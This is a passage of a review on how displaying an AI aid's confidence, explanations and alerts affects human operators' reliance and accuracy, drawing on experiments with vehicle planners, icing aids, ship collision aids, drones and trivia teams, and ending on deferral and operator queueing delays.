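*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested output confidence with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions. For 67 of them, the Recommender labeled each recommendation "somewhat confident" (60%) or "highly confident" (90%). The other 64 saw the same kinds of recommendations without labels. After each mission, all the students learned whether the Recommender and their own choice had been right.

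Each student did half the missions with a simple display and half with a detailed one. The simple display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to speed, fuel and the risk of detection. The detailed display also showed its calculations as bar graphs. For example, if the Recommender had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol would be missing from the graph. In 10% of the missions where the advice was correct, the graphs contained an error that did not affect the answer, so spotting a mistake was not enough reason to reject a plan.

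The researchers expected a low-confidence label to prompt students to examine the graphs, which would make the labels most useful with the detailed display. The table shows the results for both displays together.

| Missions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without labels | 88% | 73% | 1.99 | −0.31 | 11.3 s |
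| Group with labels, all missions | 89% | 72% | 1.98 | −0.33 | 11.1 s |
| "Somewhat confident" only | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 | 12.0 s |
| "Highly confident" only | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 | 10.3 s |

The first two rows are almost identical, and none of the differences between the groups is significant. The labels also made no significant difference to workload, trust or usability, and they did not make the detailed display more helpful.

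The students did pay attention to the labels. When the Recommender was only "somewhat confident", they took longer, reported more effort and accepted less of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good plans from bad ones, did not change significantly. The two labels shifted acceptance in opposite directions and were equally common, so their effects roughly cancelled out.

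The detailed display improved performance. Students accepted 91% of right advice with it, compared with 86% with the simple display. (One table in the paper swaps these two rates.) Sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and students decided about a second faster. However, they rejected wrong advice about equally often with both displays, at 72% and 73%, and were more inclined to agree with the Recommender when they could see its calculations.

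#### How much the labels could have helped

These rates correspond to about 85 correct choices per 100 missions with labels and 84 without. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75, so students in both groups added a good deal of their own judgment.

On the "highly confident" missions, participants' judgment did not help. They spent about 10 seconds on each mission and were right on about 44 of every 50, while accepting every recommendation would have made them right on 45. On the "somewhat confident" missions, they were right on about 41 of every 50, compared with 30 if they had accepted every recommendation.

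If both kinds of error are equally bad and sensitivity is 1.85, close to what students achieved under either label, the ideal observer's cut-off is −0.22 for "somewhat confident" and −1.19 for "highly confident". The students' average cut-offs were −0.23 and −0.53. They responded almost ideally to the weaker label but did not shift far enough towards agreeing when they saw the stronger one. People who judged colored dots with an aid also shifted too little.

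Even perfect adjustment to the labels would have improved accuracy only slightly. At the same sensitivity, an ideal observer would make about 86 correct choices in 100 without labels and 88 with them. A difference that small is hard to detect with about 65 people in each group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these labels were of little use in this task, but weaker evidence that operators can't use confidence labels in general.

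### Why confidence helped the icing pilots

McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had fewer icing-related stalls when they could see the aid's changing confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the confidence levels meant different things in the two experiments. In the icing study, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when its confidence was low. The table applies the acceptance threshold to both experiments, assuming that the operator has no other evidence and that the alternative is right whenever the advice is wrong.

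| | Icing aid | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right at high confidence | 89% | 90% |
| Advice right at low confidence | 25% | 60% |
| Best response to low confidence if both errors are equally bad | Do the opposite | Accept |
| Confidence changes the best response if accepting wrong advice is | ⅓ to 8 times as bad as rejecting right advice | 1.5 to 9 times as bad |

The high levels are nearly the same in the experiments, but the low levels fall on opposite sides of the 50% threshold, so only the pilots had reason to prefer the other response as soon as they saw low confidence.

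Showing confidence could help users of the icing aid much more than users of the Recommender. If every approach had carried one of those two confidence levels, the icing aid's overall reliability of 70% would mean high confidence about 70% of the time. A pilot who always followed the aid would be right on 70% of approaches, while one who followed it at high confidence and did the opposite at low confidence would be right on about 85%. The same calculation for the Recommender gives 75% with or without labels. The icing display could also show variable confidence, so the gain available to pilots was probably different, but the contrast with the Recommender remains.

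Some pilots said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. This rule improves accuracy when only a quarter of such advice is right, but it would have lowered accuracy in the vehicle task.

As the last row of the table shows, the Recommender's labels could also change the best response if accepting wrong advice were sufficiently worse than rejecting right advice. The experiment treated both mistakes alike because it was scored by the number of correct choices. A military unit for which one mistake is worse than the other can't assume that the labels would be as useless as they were in the experiment.

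### A ship-collision aid with the same limitation

If the threshold explanation is right, other displays should also do little to improve the choice itself when the aid's recommendations are correct more than half the time even at the lowest confidence level. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) provides a test of this with a different kind of vehicle. In its second experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid another one. A decision aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage.

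The aid recommended a turn 32 times and was right 24 times, or 75%. Its displayed confidence fell as the collision problems became harder.

| Difficulty | Turn recommendations | Displayed confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 59% |

The confidence percentages made no significant difference to how safely students steered or how often they followed the aid. Students followed 76% of its correct turn recommendations with confidence information and 75% without it. The display was meant to help people catch errors, but students followed more of the wrong recommendations with it (61%) than without it (51%), although this difference was not significant.

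Even on the hard problems, the aid was more likely right than wrong, so a low figure alone was no reason to turn the other way. The percentages were also poorly calibrated. The aid's accuracy varied by about 41 percentage points between easy and hard problems, but the displayed figures varied by 15 at most. A student who saw 78% could not know that the aid never made a mistake at that level. The experiment doesn't show whether a display of 100%, 73% and 59% would have worked better.

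The two experiments also linked confidence to the task in opposite ways, and neither way produced a benefit. In Pharmer and colleagues' experiment, confidence was lower on visibly harder problems, so the percentage may have partly duplicated what students could already see. In the Recommender experiment, the researchers assigned the labels at random among missions with right advice and, separately, among missions with wrong advice. The labels therefore gave students new information, but nothing on the map explained why the Recommender was less confident.

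Pharmer and colleagues had more success with instructions given before the task. Students who learned that the aid took the navigation rules into account followed more of its turn recommendations than participants in an earlier study did, and they stayed farther from the other ship. The two groups came from separate studies, so they may have differed in other ways.

### Other explanations for the conflict

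The acceptance threshold explains much of the difference between the icing and vehicle results, but the experiments differ in at least three other respects.

**Concurrent tasks.** The pilots had to fly the aircraft while they dealt with the ice, whereas the students had only the vehicle task. The students used about 11 of the 25 seconds allowed for each mission, so they had time to check every plan. A second task would have given them a reason to save time. By accepting each "highly confident" plan at once, a student could have freed about 10 seconds on half the missions without making more mistakes. Similarly, the graded alarm in the simulated chemical plant let people get more of their other work done. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a second task. The new experiment should also measure performance on that task, since the benefit may appear only there.

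Instructor pilots could use low confidence to decide how soon to reverse a response that wasn't working, whereas students choosing vehicles could not revise a choice. But people don't need expertise to use graded confidence, because students benefited from the graded alarms. The students choosing vehicles had also practiced their own task, completing 200 missions with feedback.

**Inputs and outputs.** Unlike the Recommender's labels, the statements in the American experiments gave a source of doubt. This could explain why the third display in Mercado and colleagues' experiment was associated with better discrimination, while the Recommender's labels changed only operators' readiness to agree. The explanation is plausible and fits Tatasciore and colleagues' view that the two kinds of information may affect operators through different mental processes.

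The evidence for it is still indirect. In the American experiments, participants could find errors by comparing the plan with messages that the agent had not seen. In the Australian one, they had to find a mistake in the agent's arithmetic or notice a symbol missing from a graph. The first kind of error may be easier to catch once someone is looking for it. The American displays also added uncertainty on top of other information, and neither experiment cleanly isolated its effect.

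A better comparison would use one task with four displays that show input uncertainty, confidence in the output, both, or neither. The agent should make some errors caused by missing information and others caused by miscalculation. Showing input uncertainty might help most when the agent can identify which facts it lacks, while showing confidence in the output might help most when testers have measured how often the agent miscalculates. Neither would help much when the agent fails to detect that a fact is missing.

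### Follow-up experiments

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested other ways of improving reliance in unmanned-vehicle missions. Some participants received feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make them more accurate, but more detailed information about the agent's reasoning did, as in the 2024 experiment. Like a low-confidence label, a general instruction to be careful leaves the operator to find out what is wrong with the plan.

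Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the agent's recommendation from the information that supports it. Participants decided faster and more accurately when they received recommendations. The supporting information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to help most when there was no recommendation. The experiment did not include confidence labels, but its results suggest that operators use details of the agent's reasoning mainly to check a proposed answer, not to work out their own.

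Confidence scores had a much larger effect in a study outside the vehicle task. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with a decision aid. Well-calibrated scores improved their accuracy by 20%, while miscalibrated ones improved it by only 2% and left people more prone to both over-reliance and under-reliance. Pharmer and colleagues' percentages were miscalibrated, which is a reason to treat their result with some caution. Miscalibration doesn't explain the Recommender result, since those labels matched the agent's accuracy exactly. Puzzles also differ from missions in that a person can often verify a proposed solution with certainty.

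In another approach, the system, rather than the operator, does the final weighing of confidence. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* that people often misjudge when to accept an AI's recommendation. In their method, the human and the AI each give an answer and a confidence level, and the system adopts the answer with the higher confidence. They tested it with 100 participants in a simulated robot mission.

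Applying this rule to the Recommender would mean following the agent's advice whenever the agent was 90% confident and the operator was less confident. This would correct the students' tendency to give "highly confident" advice too little weight. But the rule depends on both the agent's and the operator's confidence being calibrated. An operator who reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time would overrule the agent when its advice is most reliable.

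## How operators misread, ignore or distrust confidence information

An operator can know what a confidence label means and still give it the wrong weight. Students choosing between vehicle plans treated "highly confident" advice as if it were right about 73% of the time, although they had learned that the label meant 90%.

### Distorted probabilities

People often treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. One standard model of this, which *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) describes, uses log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If p is the true probability and q is the perceived one, then:

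ln(q / (1 − q)) = γ ln(p / (1 − p)) + k

When γ is below 1, operators perceive high and low probabilities as less extreme than they are. With γ = 0.6 and k = 0, a score of 99% feels like 94%, and 90% feels like 79%. The agent is wrong ten times as often at 90% as at 99%, but to this operator it seems wrong only about three and a half times as often. The operator may therefore waste time checking advice that is almost always right.

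A γ above 1 produces the opposite distortion. Researchers have found both patterns, sometimes in the same person on different tasks, so a designer can't correct for them with one fixed formula. The vehicle results fit a γ below 1, but the students may have understood the 90% correctly and preferred their own judgment.

### Scores taken as verdicts

Operators can also give a score too much weight, treating a high percentage as "yes" and a low one as "no". For example, some pilots in the icing experiment always opposed low-confidence advice. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, looked for this tendency in 41 students who searched simulated radar images for an enemy target. Each image appeared for one second, and then an aid showed its confidence that a target was present. These scores matched how often a target was actually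 present.

| Confidence shown | Images with a target | False alarms, clear images | False alarms, poor images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 58% |
| 75% | 75% | 63% | 81% |
| No aid | 50% | 36% | 57% |

Spain and Bliss see the rise in false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence, and compare it to people using automated cues as a substitute for thinking. But an ideal observer would also report more targets when targets are more common. Based on the published averages, students were right on about 70% of the clear images with a 75% score, but would have been right on 75% if they had reported a target every time. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, these students relied on the score too little. If a false alarm were four times as bad as a miss, a target would have to be at least 80% likely to justify reporting it, so a 75% score alone would not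 be enough.

The aid's reputation also influenced the students, which is harder to defend. Half read that the aid was highly advanced and half that it was obsolete, although the scores meant the same for both groups. On poor images with a score of 50%, which favors neither answer, the students who read that the aid was advanced gave false alarms 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the others.

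### The operator's own confidence

An operator who disagrees with an agent has to compare the agent's confidence score with their own certainty. An overconfident operator will overrule advice that is more reliable than their own judgment.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone before seeing an AI's answer. Each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. The researchers had told participants that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time, yet participants were right only about 50% of the time after seeing its answers. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate.

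How much weight people give an agent's estimate also depends on how accurate they believe the agent is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) asked people to estimate the chance that someone in a photograph was over 21, and measured how much weight they gave an AI's estimate. People who were 20 points more confident in their own estimates gave the AI about 6 percentage points less weight, while those who believed the AI was 20 points more accurate gave it about 7 points more.

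People who are overconfident in their own judgment may reject an AI's answer even when its confidence score is high. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), some participants kept their wrong answers even when the AI was correct and highly confident.

Expertise may not stop people from ignoring correct AI advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players in tournaments where each team had two AI teammates. Teams agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams failed to use the other AI's correct advice more often, 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were particularly susceptible to this.

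The players had reason to doubt the scores, because when they disagreed with the AIs, choosing an answer by the AIs' stated confidence was hardly better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful and made people 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Operators rarely know that a displayed score is miscalibrated. In Conlon and colleagues' robot task, participants followed randomly chosen self-assessment reports much as they followed informed ones.

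Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested miscalibration more directly. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, compared with about 65% for people working alone. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

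In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice tasks without being told the right answers. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognized the problem. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right, and trust didn't differ significantly between groups.

This failure is understandable, because without the answers people could only check whether the AI agreed with them. Even with the answers, ten tasks are too few to detect a 10-point gap, because at 70% accuracy the standard error over ten tasks is 14 percentage points. Reducing the error to 5 points would take more than 80 tasks.

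A second experiment added a warning. Before practice, its 126 new participants read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also got feedback on each practice task and on overall accuracy. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognized the problem. All participants did 30 more tasks without feedback.

| AI's average confidence | AI advice adopted, no warning | AI advice adopted, with warning | Accuracy gain, no warning | Accuracy gain, with warning |
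|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The warning reduced over-reliance on the overconfident AI but replaced it with under-reliance. People accepted less of its advice, both wrong and right, and their accuracy did not significantly improve. They adopted much less advice than people with the well-calibrated AI, whereas correcting accurately for the inflated scores would probably have led them to adopt about as much. The warning did not significantly change adoption or accuracy for the underconfident AI.

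The warning's wording may have contributed to this overcorrection. The warning illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Giving the actual figures, 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, might have worked better.

Miscalibration is even harder to notice if it develops during a mission. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, reviews how trust changes over time. Trust depends heavily on its previous level and changes more after failures than after successes. When a system's reliability is constant, people also adjust their trust less and less as they gain experience. That is sensible while nothing changes, but it could make an experienced operator slow to react when fog or a new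 sensor makes a familiar confidence score unreliable.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Operators can trust an agent less when it shows how uncertain it is. Drivers trusted a car less when it showed a confidence value for its prediction about a pedestrian, and participants in the IMPACT experiment trusted the agent's suggestions most when they came with no uncertainty information.

In Li and colleagues' study, the warning and feedback lowered trust in the overconfident and underconfident AIs but did not significantly lower trust in the well-calibrated one. People lost trust in the two poorly calibrated AIs' predictions as well as their confidence scores. Average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 5.2 without the warning and 4.4 with it, although the predictions were equally accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by social rules, seeing overconfidence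 as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

Showing uncertainty can protect trust when the agent later makes a mistake. With the Recommender's labels, 20 of every 25 errors come with the weaker label, so an operator who notices this has a reason to keep relying on the stronger label. Without labels, every error gives the operator reason to doubt all the advice. A confident error is especially damaging because it discredits both the answer and the confidence score. In one trivia match, an AI teammate answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

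In Beller and colleagues' experiment, drivers who were shown an uncertain-looking face trusted the automation more than those who weren't, even though it failed for both groups. This supports the argument, but the experiment did not isolate how a warning affects trust after a particular failure.

In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and found that few measured how people's reliance changed after an error. In the one study that deliberately introduced AI errors, reliance fell less than reported trust. Fike and colleagues also describe research suggesting that repairing trust may require different information, such as an apology or an explanation, than building it does.

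Showing low confidence may lower operators' trust in an agent at first but protect it after the agent makes a mistake. A study that measures trust only once can't detect both effects. A fair test would expose two groups of operators to the same error, show only one group low confidence beforehand, and measure trust and reliance in both groups before and after the error.

### When person and machine make the same mistakes

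Even operators who respond sensibly to confidence scores may gain nothing from them. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether individuals in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, received help from an AI, and then chose between its prediction and their own. For half of them, the help included how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar cases.

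People who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores therefore helped people match their reliance to the AI's reliability, but did not significantly improve final accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the same cases were hard for the AI and for people. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was more accurate at every confidence level, so people had no better judgment of their own to rely on when its confidence score was low.

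The table uses an invented example to show why this matters. The agent is right on 90% of its high-confidence cases and 60% of its low-confidence cases, and the two are equally common. Three operators, whose own answers are each right 65% of the time overall, choose whether to use their own answer or the agent's at each confidence level.

| Operator's strength | Right on the agent's high-confidence cases | Right on its low-confidence cases | Best joint accuracy |
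|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the agent's | 78% | 52% | 75% |
| Equally good on both | 65% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Good where the agent is weak | 50% | 80% | 85% |

The first operator should always follow the agent, so the score can't help. The third gains 10 percentage points from the same score. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this kind of advantage by telling some participants the person's marital status, which the AI didn't have, but this made no significant difference to how much they relied on the AI. The trivia tournament had more success, because its questions were written so that humans and AIs would have different weaknesses. The combined teams did better than humans or AIs alone.

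#### Letting the more confident one decide

In the simulated robot mission by Nguyen and colleagues, participants drove two robots through a doorway and judged which one responded to the controls with less delay. An AI that was right 70% of the time then gave its own answer. The participant and the AI each rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and participants could revise their answer. Software adopted the more confident of the two answers.

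When the participant and the AI disagreed, taking the more confident answer was significantly more accurate than letting the participant make the final choice. With the better of two AIs, the more confident answer was right 64% of the time, and the participant's final choice was right 60% of the time. The paper also reports 75% accuracy for the more confident answer with this AI, apparently because that figure includes cases where the participant and the AI agreed. The corresponding figure for the other AI was 70%.

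The paper calls the two AIs well calibrated and poorly calibrated, but it sorted them by discrimination, meaning how well an AI's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Participants also made more harmful and fewer helpful changes to their answers with the AI that discriminated poorly. In simulated pairings with that AI, the rule did no better than always following the more accurate partner.

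The experiment may also make the rule look better than it would be in practice. The AI's confidence was based on the records of earlier participants, not on the drive it was judging. A real aid that analyzed the same video as the operator would probably make more of the same mistakes as the operator.

#### Reasons as well as scores

A fuller explanation can give operators something to check when a confidence score leaves them undecided. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, had participants diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with an AI agent called Daphne, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words in one session and gave numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications in the other.

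High uncertainty about the diagnosis reduced performance, trust, reliance, satisfaction and participants' confidence. The fuller version improved performance especially when uncertainty was high. Because it changed both the score format and the justification, the experiment can't show which change helped. The justification is the more likely cause. If two faults have likelihoods of 45% and 40%, an operator can't easily choose between them from the numbers alone, but can use a reason such as a falling pressure reading to decide where to look.

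Other explanations have helped less. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, bars showed how much each fact about a person had contributed to the AI's prediction. The bars improved neither reliance nor accuracy, although only nine people saw them. They gave participants no new evidence for checking the AI's reasoning.

### Adjusting scores to how people respond

If people consistently give confidence scores the wrong weight, a designer could change the scores to compensate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks, including dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. The advice was an average of earlier participants' answers and was roughly calibrated. After seeing it, people changed their response only about half the time.

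Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict these changes and used it to find the scores that would lead to the best final answers. If A is the log odds of the original confidence, the display shows:

shown confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αA + β)))

With α and β both equal to 1, a score of 60% becomes 80%, 75% becomes 89%, and 90% becomes 96%. In experiments with new participants, inflated scores led to more accurate final answers than unmodified scores did. In Britain, the gain was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for identifying cities.

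This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that people were less accurate with an overconfident AI than with a calibrated one. The results may differ because the advice had a larger advantage over people in one study than in the other. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%, so almost anything that made people follow it more would help. Li and colleagues' AI was only about 5 points better than its users. Inflated scores make people follow both right and wrong advice more often, so they are risky when the agent has little advantage or loses it in new conditions.

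The main objection is that the adjusted figure is no longer true. An operator who reads 80% when the agent is right 60% of the time can't use that figure to apply an acceptance threshold, combine it with other evidence or justify a decision afterwards. Different operators also need different corrections. Anyone who discovers the inflation may stop trusting the predictions too, as Li and colleagues' participants did. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and is not ready for practical use. They did not test whether people adapt to the inflated scores over time.

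#### Adjusting the score without making it false

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, propose an adjustment that avoids this objection. They prove that even a perfectly calibrated score can prevent a rational person from making the best decisions. In the table's invented example, an agent shows the probability that a contact is hostile. Half the time the operator already doubts that the contact is hostile, and half the time the operator is already fairly sure that it is.

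| Agent's score | Hostile when the operator is doubtful | Hostile when the operator is fairly sure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| 70% | 45% | 95% | 70% |

The 60% and 70% scores are both calibrated on average. Yet if both errors are equally bad, a doubtful operator should treat the contact as hostile when the score is 60% but not when it is 70%. A sensible operator would not guess that the higher score calls for the opposite response.

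The remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the operator's own confidence. A doubtful operator would then see 55% or 45%, and a fairly sure one would see 65% or 95%. Each number matches how often the contact is hostile in similar cases, and a higher number always means the contact is more likely to be hostile.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea with 703 people in a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile, and could change their guess after seeing a calibrated AI's confidence. The researchers controlled how well the AI's confidence aligned with the participants' own by choosing which cards to show.

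When people's first guess was not the best one, those with a better fit switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those with the worst fit. Recalibrating the scores for the worst-fitting group helped that group by only about 2 points. Poor fit is therefore a real obstacle, as the theory predicts, but recalibration removed little of it. The researchers created the poor fit deliberately by showing misleading cards, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary work.

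To use this method, a control room would have to ask operators for their own confidence before showing them the agent's, which takes time, and collect enough past cases at each confidence level. Two operators could also see different figures for the same contact, with both figures correct. The adjusted score already takes the operator's view into account, so an operator who then adjusts it towards their own impression counts that impression twice.

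## When to show uncertainty and how to train for it

Operators can overlook a confidence figure that is always on the screen, and may never see one that appears only on request. Designers therefore have to decide when to show confidence as well as how, and operators need training in using it.

### Continuous, on-request and triggered display

A continuous display lets operators see trends, as the icing pilots could, but they have to keep checking it to notice a change. Fast-changing information makes this harder. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes a prototype helmet display for a pilot whose aircraft flies a dogfight by itself. It showed whether the aircraft was in an offensive, neutral or defensive position, and its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The software reassessed the fight in fractions of a second, and Taylor concludes that such a display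 has to change slowly enough for people to follow. Some pilots wanted to see the position indicator only when the aircraft was on the defensive.

If a display appears only on request, operators have to suspect a problem before they look. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of getting an agent's explanations in a multi-vehicle simulation. Operators trusted the agent more when they could request the information they wanted than when they had to step through it in a fixed order, and they performed at least as well. Both groups had to act to get the information, so the experiment doesn't show that a request button is better than a permanent display.

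Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues examined whether operators should choose how much an agent shows them in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025). More information made operators more accurate, but letting them choose the amount was no better than a fixed setting.

A triggered display appears only when confidence crosses a limit. Operators don't have to monitor it, but it interrupts them, and it can flag correct advice (a false alarm) or fail to flag wrong advice (a miss). The table shows both errors for the earlier example of 100 recommendations, 20 at each of the calibrated scores 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%.

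| Alert when confidence is below | Alerts | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy of advice without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 16 | 80% |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 9 | 85% |
| 80% | 60 | 39 | 4 | 90% |

More than half of the alerts are false alarms at every setting, which risks the cry-wolf effect. Operators may also assume that advice without an alert is right, but with the 60% limit, one in five such recommendations is wrong. A score that hovers around the limit would make the alert flicker. Designers can prevent this by using two limits, for example showing the alert below 70% and removing it only above 75%.

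*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of guidelines, suggests changing how results are presented when confidence crosses a threshold. It also advises against showing low-confidence results if confidence is known to match quality. That may suit a consumer app, but not a targeting system, where leaving out low-confidence results can hide real targets.

### Alerts based on what the operator does

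A low score needs no alert if the operator is already checking the advice. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested cues that appeared only when someone seemed to trust an agent too much. Software can't observe trust directly, so they inferred it from choices. A person who hands a task to the agent presumably expects it to do better than they would. If P_auto is the agent's chance of success and P_man is the person's, then:

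- Over-trust means choosing the agent when P_man > P_auto.
- Under-trust means doing the task manually when P_man < P_auto.

The experiment covered only over-trust. The software gave a cue when a participant over-trusted the agent on the current task and on at least one of the previous two.

Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and, at each checkpoint, either let the drone look for potholes or inspected a picture themselves. After six checkpoints a storm began, and the drone's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%. An indicator always showed everyone the drone's current reliability. Four groups also received a cue when the software detected over-trust. The cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

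The table covers the 116 participants who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. Here, sensitivity (d′) measures how well the person and the drone together distinguished potholes from clear road.

| Cue | Manual inspections before the storm | Manual inspections during the storm | d′ during the storm | Correct during the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
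| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |
| Message | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |

Participants without a cue did not significantly change their behavior, although they could see the storm and the falling reliability figure. All four groups with cues inspected more checkpoints themselves once the storm began, but only the message group differed significantly from the group without cues during the storm, in both manual inspections and d′. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Okamura and Yamada think the message worked best because it referred to the participant's choice, while the other cues were only general warnings.

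The experiment doesn't show whether the timing of the cues mattered, because no group saw the same message at random moments or throughout the storm. Some participants may also have relied on the drone to save time, because the researchers estimate that the time limit allowed only about 14 manual inspections across the 22 checkpoints participants had to complete. Okamura and Yamada suggest accounting for such reasons by multiplying P_man by a factor below 1. The results exclude another 78 people who did not get far enough, mostly because they steered the drone off the route.

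The method also depends on good estimates of P_man and P_auto. Suppose the software assumes people are right 75% of the time, but a storm cuts their accuracy to 45% and the drone's to 50%. The cue would then push people towards the worse choice.

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tried to predict whether showing a confidence score would help. Their software estimates the probability r that a person will give the current task to the AI, both with and without the score on screen. It compares each estimate with p, the AI's chance of success, and shows the score if:

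|r without score − p| − |r with score − p| > threshold

(The paper prints the inequality in reverse, but its explanation of the threshold fits this version.) In one case, p was 85%, and the software predicted that the participant would choose the AI 66% of the time with the score and 35% without it. Showing the score would narrow the gap from 50 points to 20, so the software showed it, and the participant correctly chose the AI.

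The task was to read distorted characters in 60 images, and the AI was right about half the time. When scores appeared at random moments, people who saw fewer of them were worse at choosing the AI only for images it would read correctly. When the software selected the moments, showing fewer scores made little difference. This supports the value of good timing, although the two groups came from separate recruitment rounds.

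The software also missed some moments when a score would have helped. One participant saw the AI fail three times in a row and stopped using it. The software still predicted a 96% chance that the participant would choose the AI on the fifth image, so it showed no score. The participant did the task manually, although the AI would have been right.

### Warnings about one aid among several

Drawing operators' attention to one aid can take it away from another. In *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability*, Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022) had 271 naval aviation trainees supervise several simulated unmanned aircraft for 42 minutes. The trainees had three automated aids but weren't told that the aids differed in reliability. Halfway through, an alert warned them that the least reliable aid might falter.

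After the alert, trainees performed better with the aid it named but worse with one of the others, so their overall performance did not improve. They may have checked the named aid more and the other one less, although fatigue could also have contributed. In a study of only the named aid, the alert would have appeared to work. Devlin and colleagues conclude that messages about uncertainty should also warn of unintended effects on the rest of the task.

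### Handing doubtful cases to the operator

An agent can also act on its own uncertainty. In deferral, a classifier passes a doubtful image to a person instead of labeling it. A vehicle can lower its autonomy by slowing down, stopping or requesting approval for each move. Takeover requests in automated cars work this way.

Deferral sends doubtful cases to a person, but it takes up that person's time. Suppose a classifier makes 200 detections an hour and defers 15% of them. At two minutes each, those 30 cases fill one operator's entire hour.

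Delays start before the hour is full, because cases don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes a fixed time s, queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a case:

wait = s × u / (2(1 − u))

Here u is the share of the operator's time that the cases take up.

| Share deferred | Cases per hour | Work per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 20 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
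| 10% | 20 | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 14% | 28 | 56 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 15% | 30 | 60 minutes | keeps growing |

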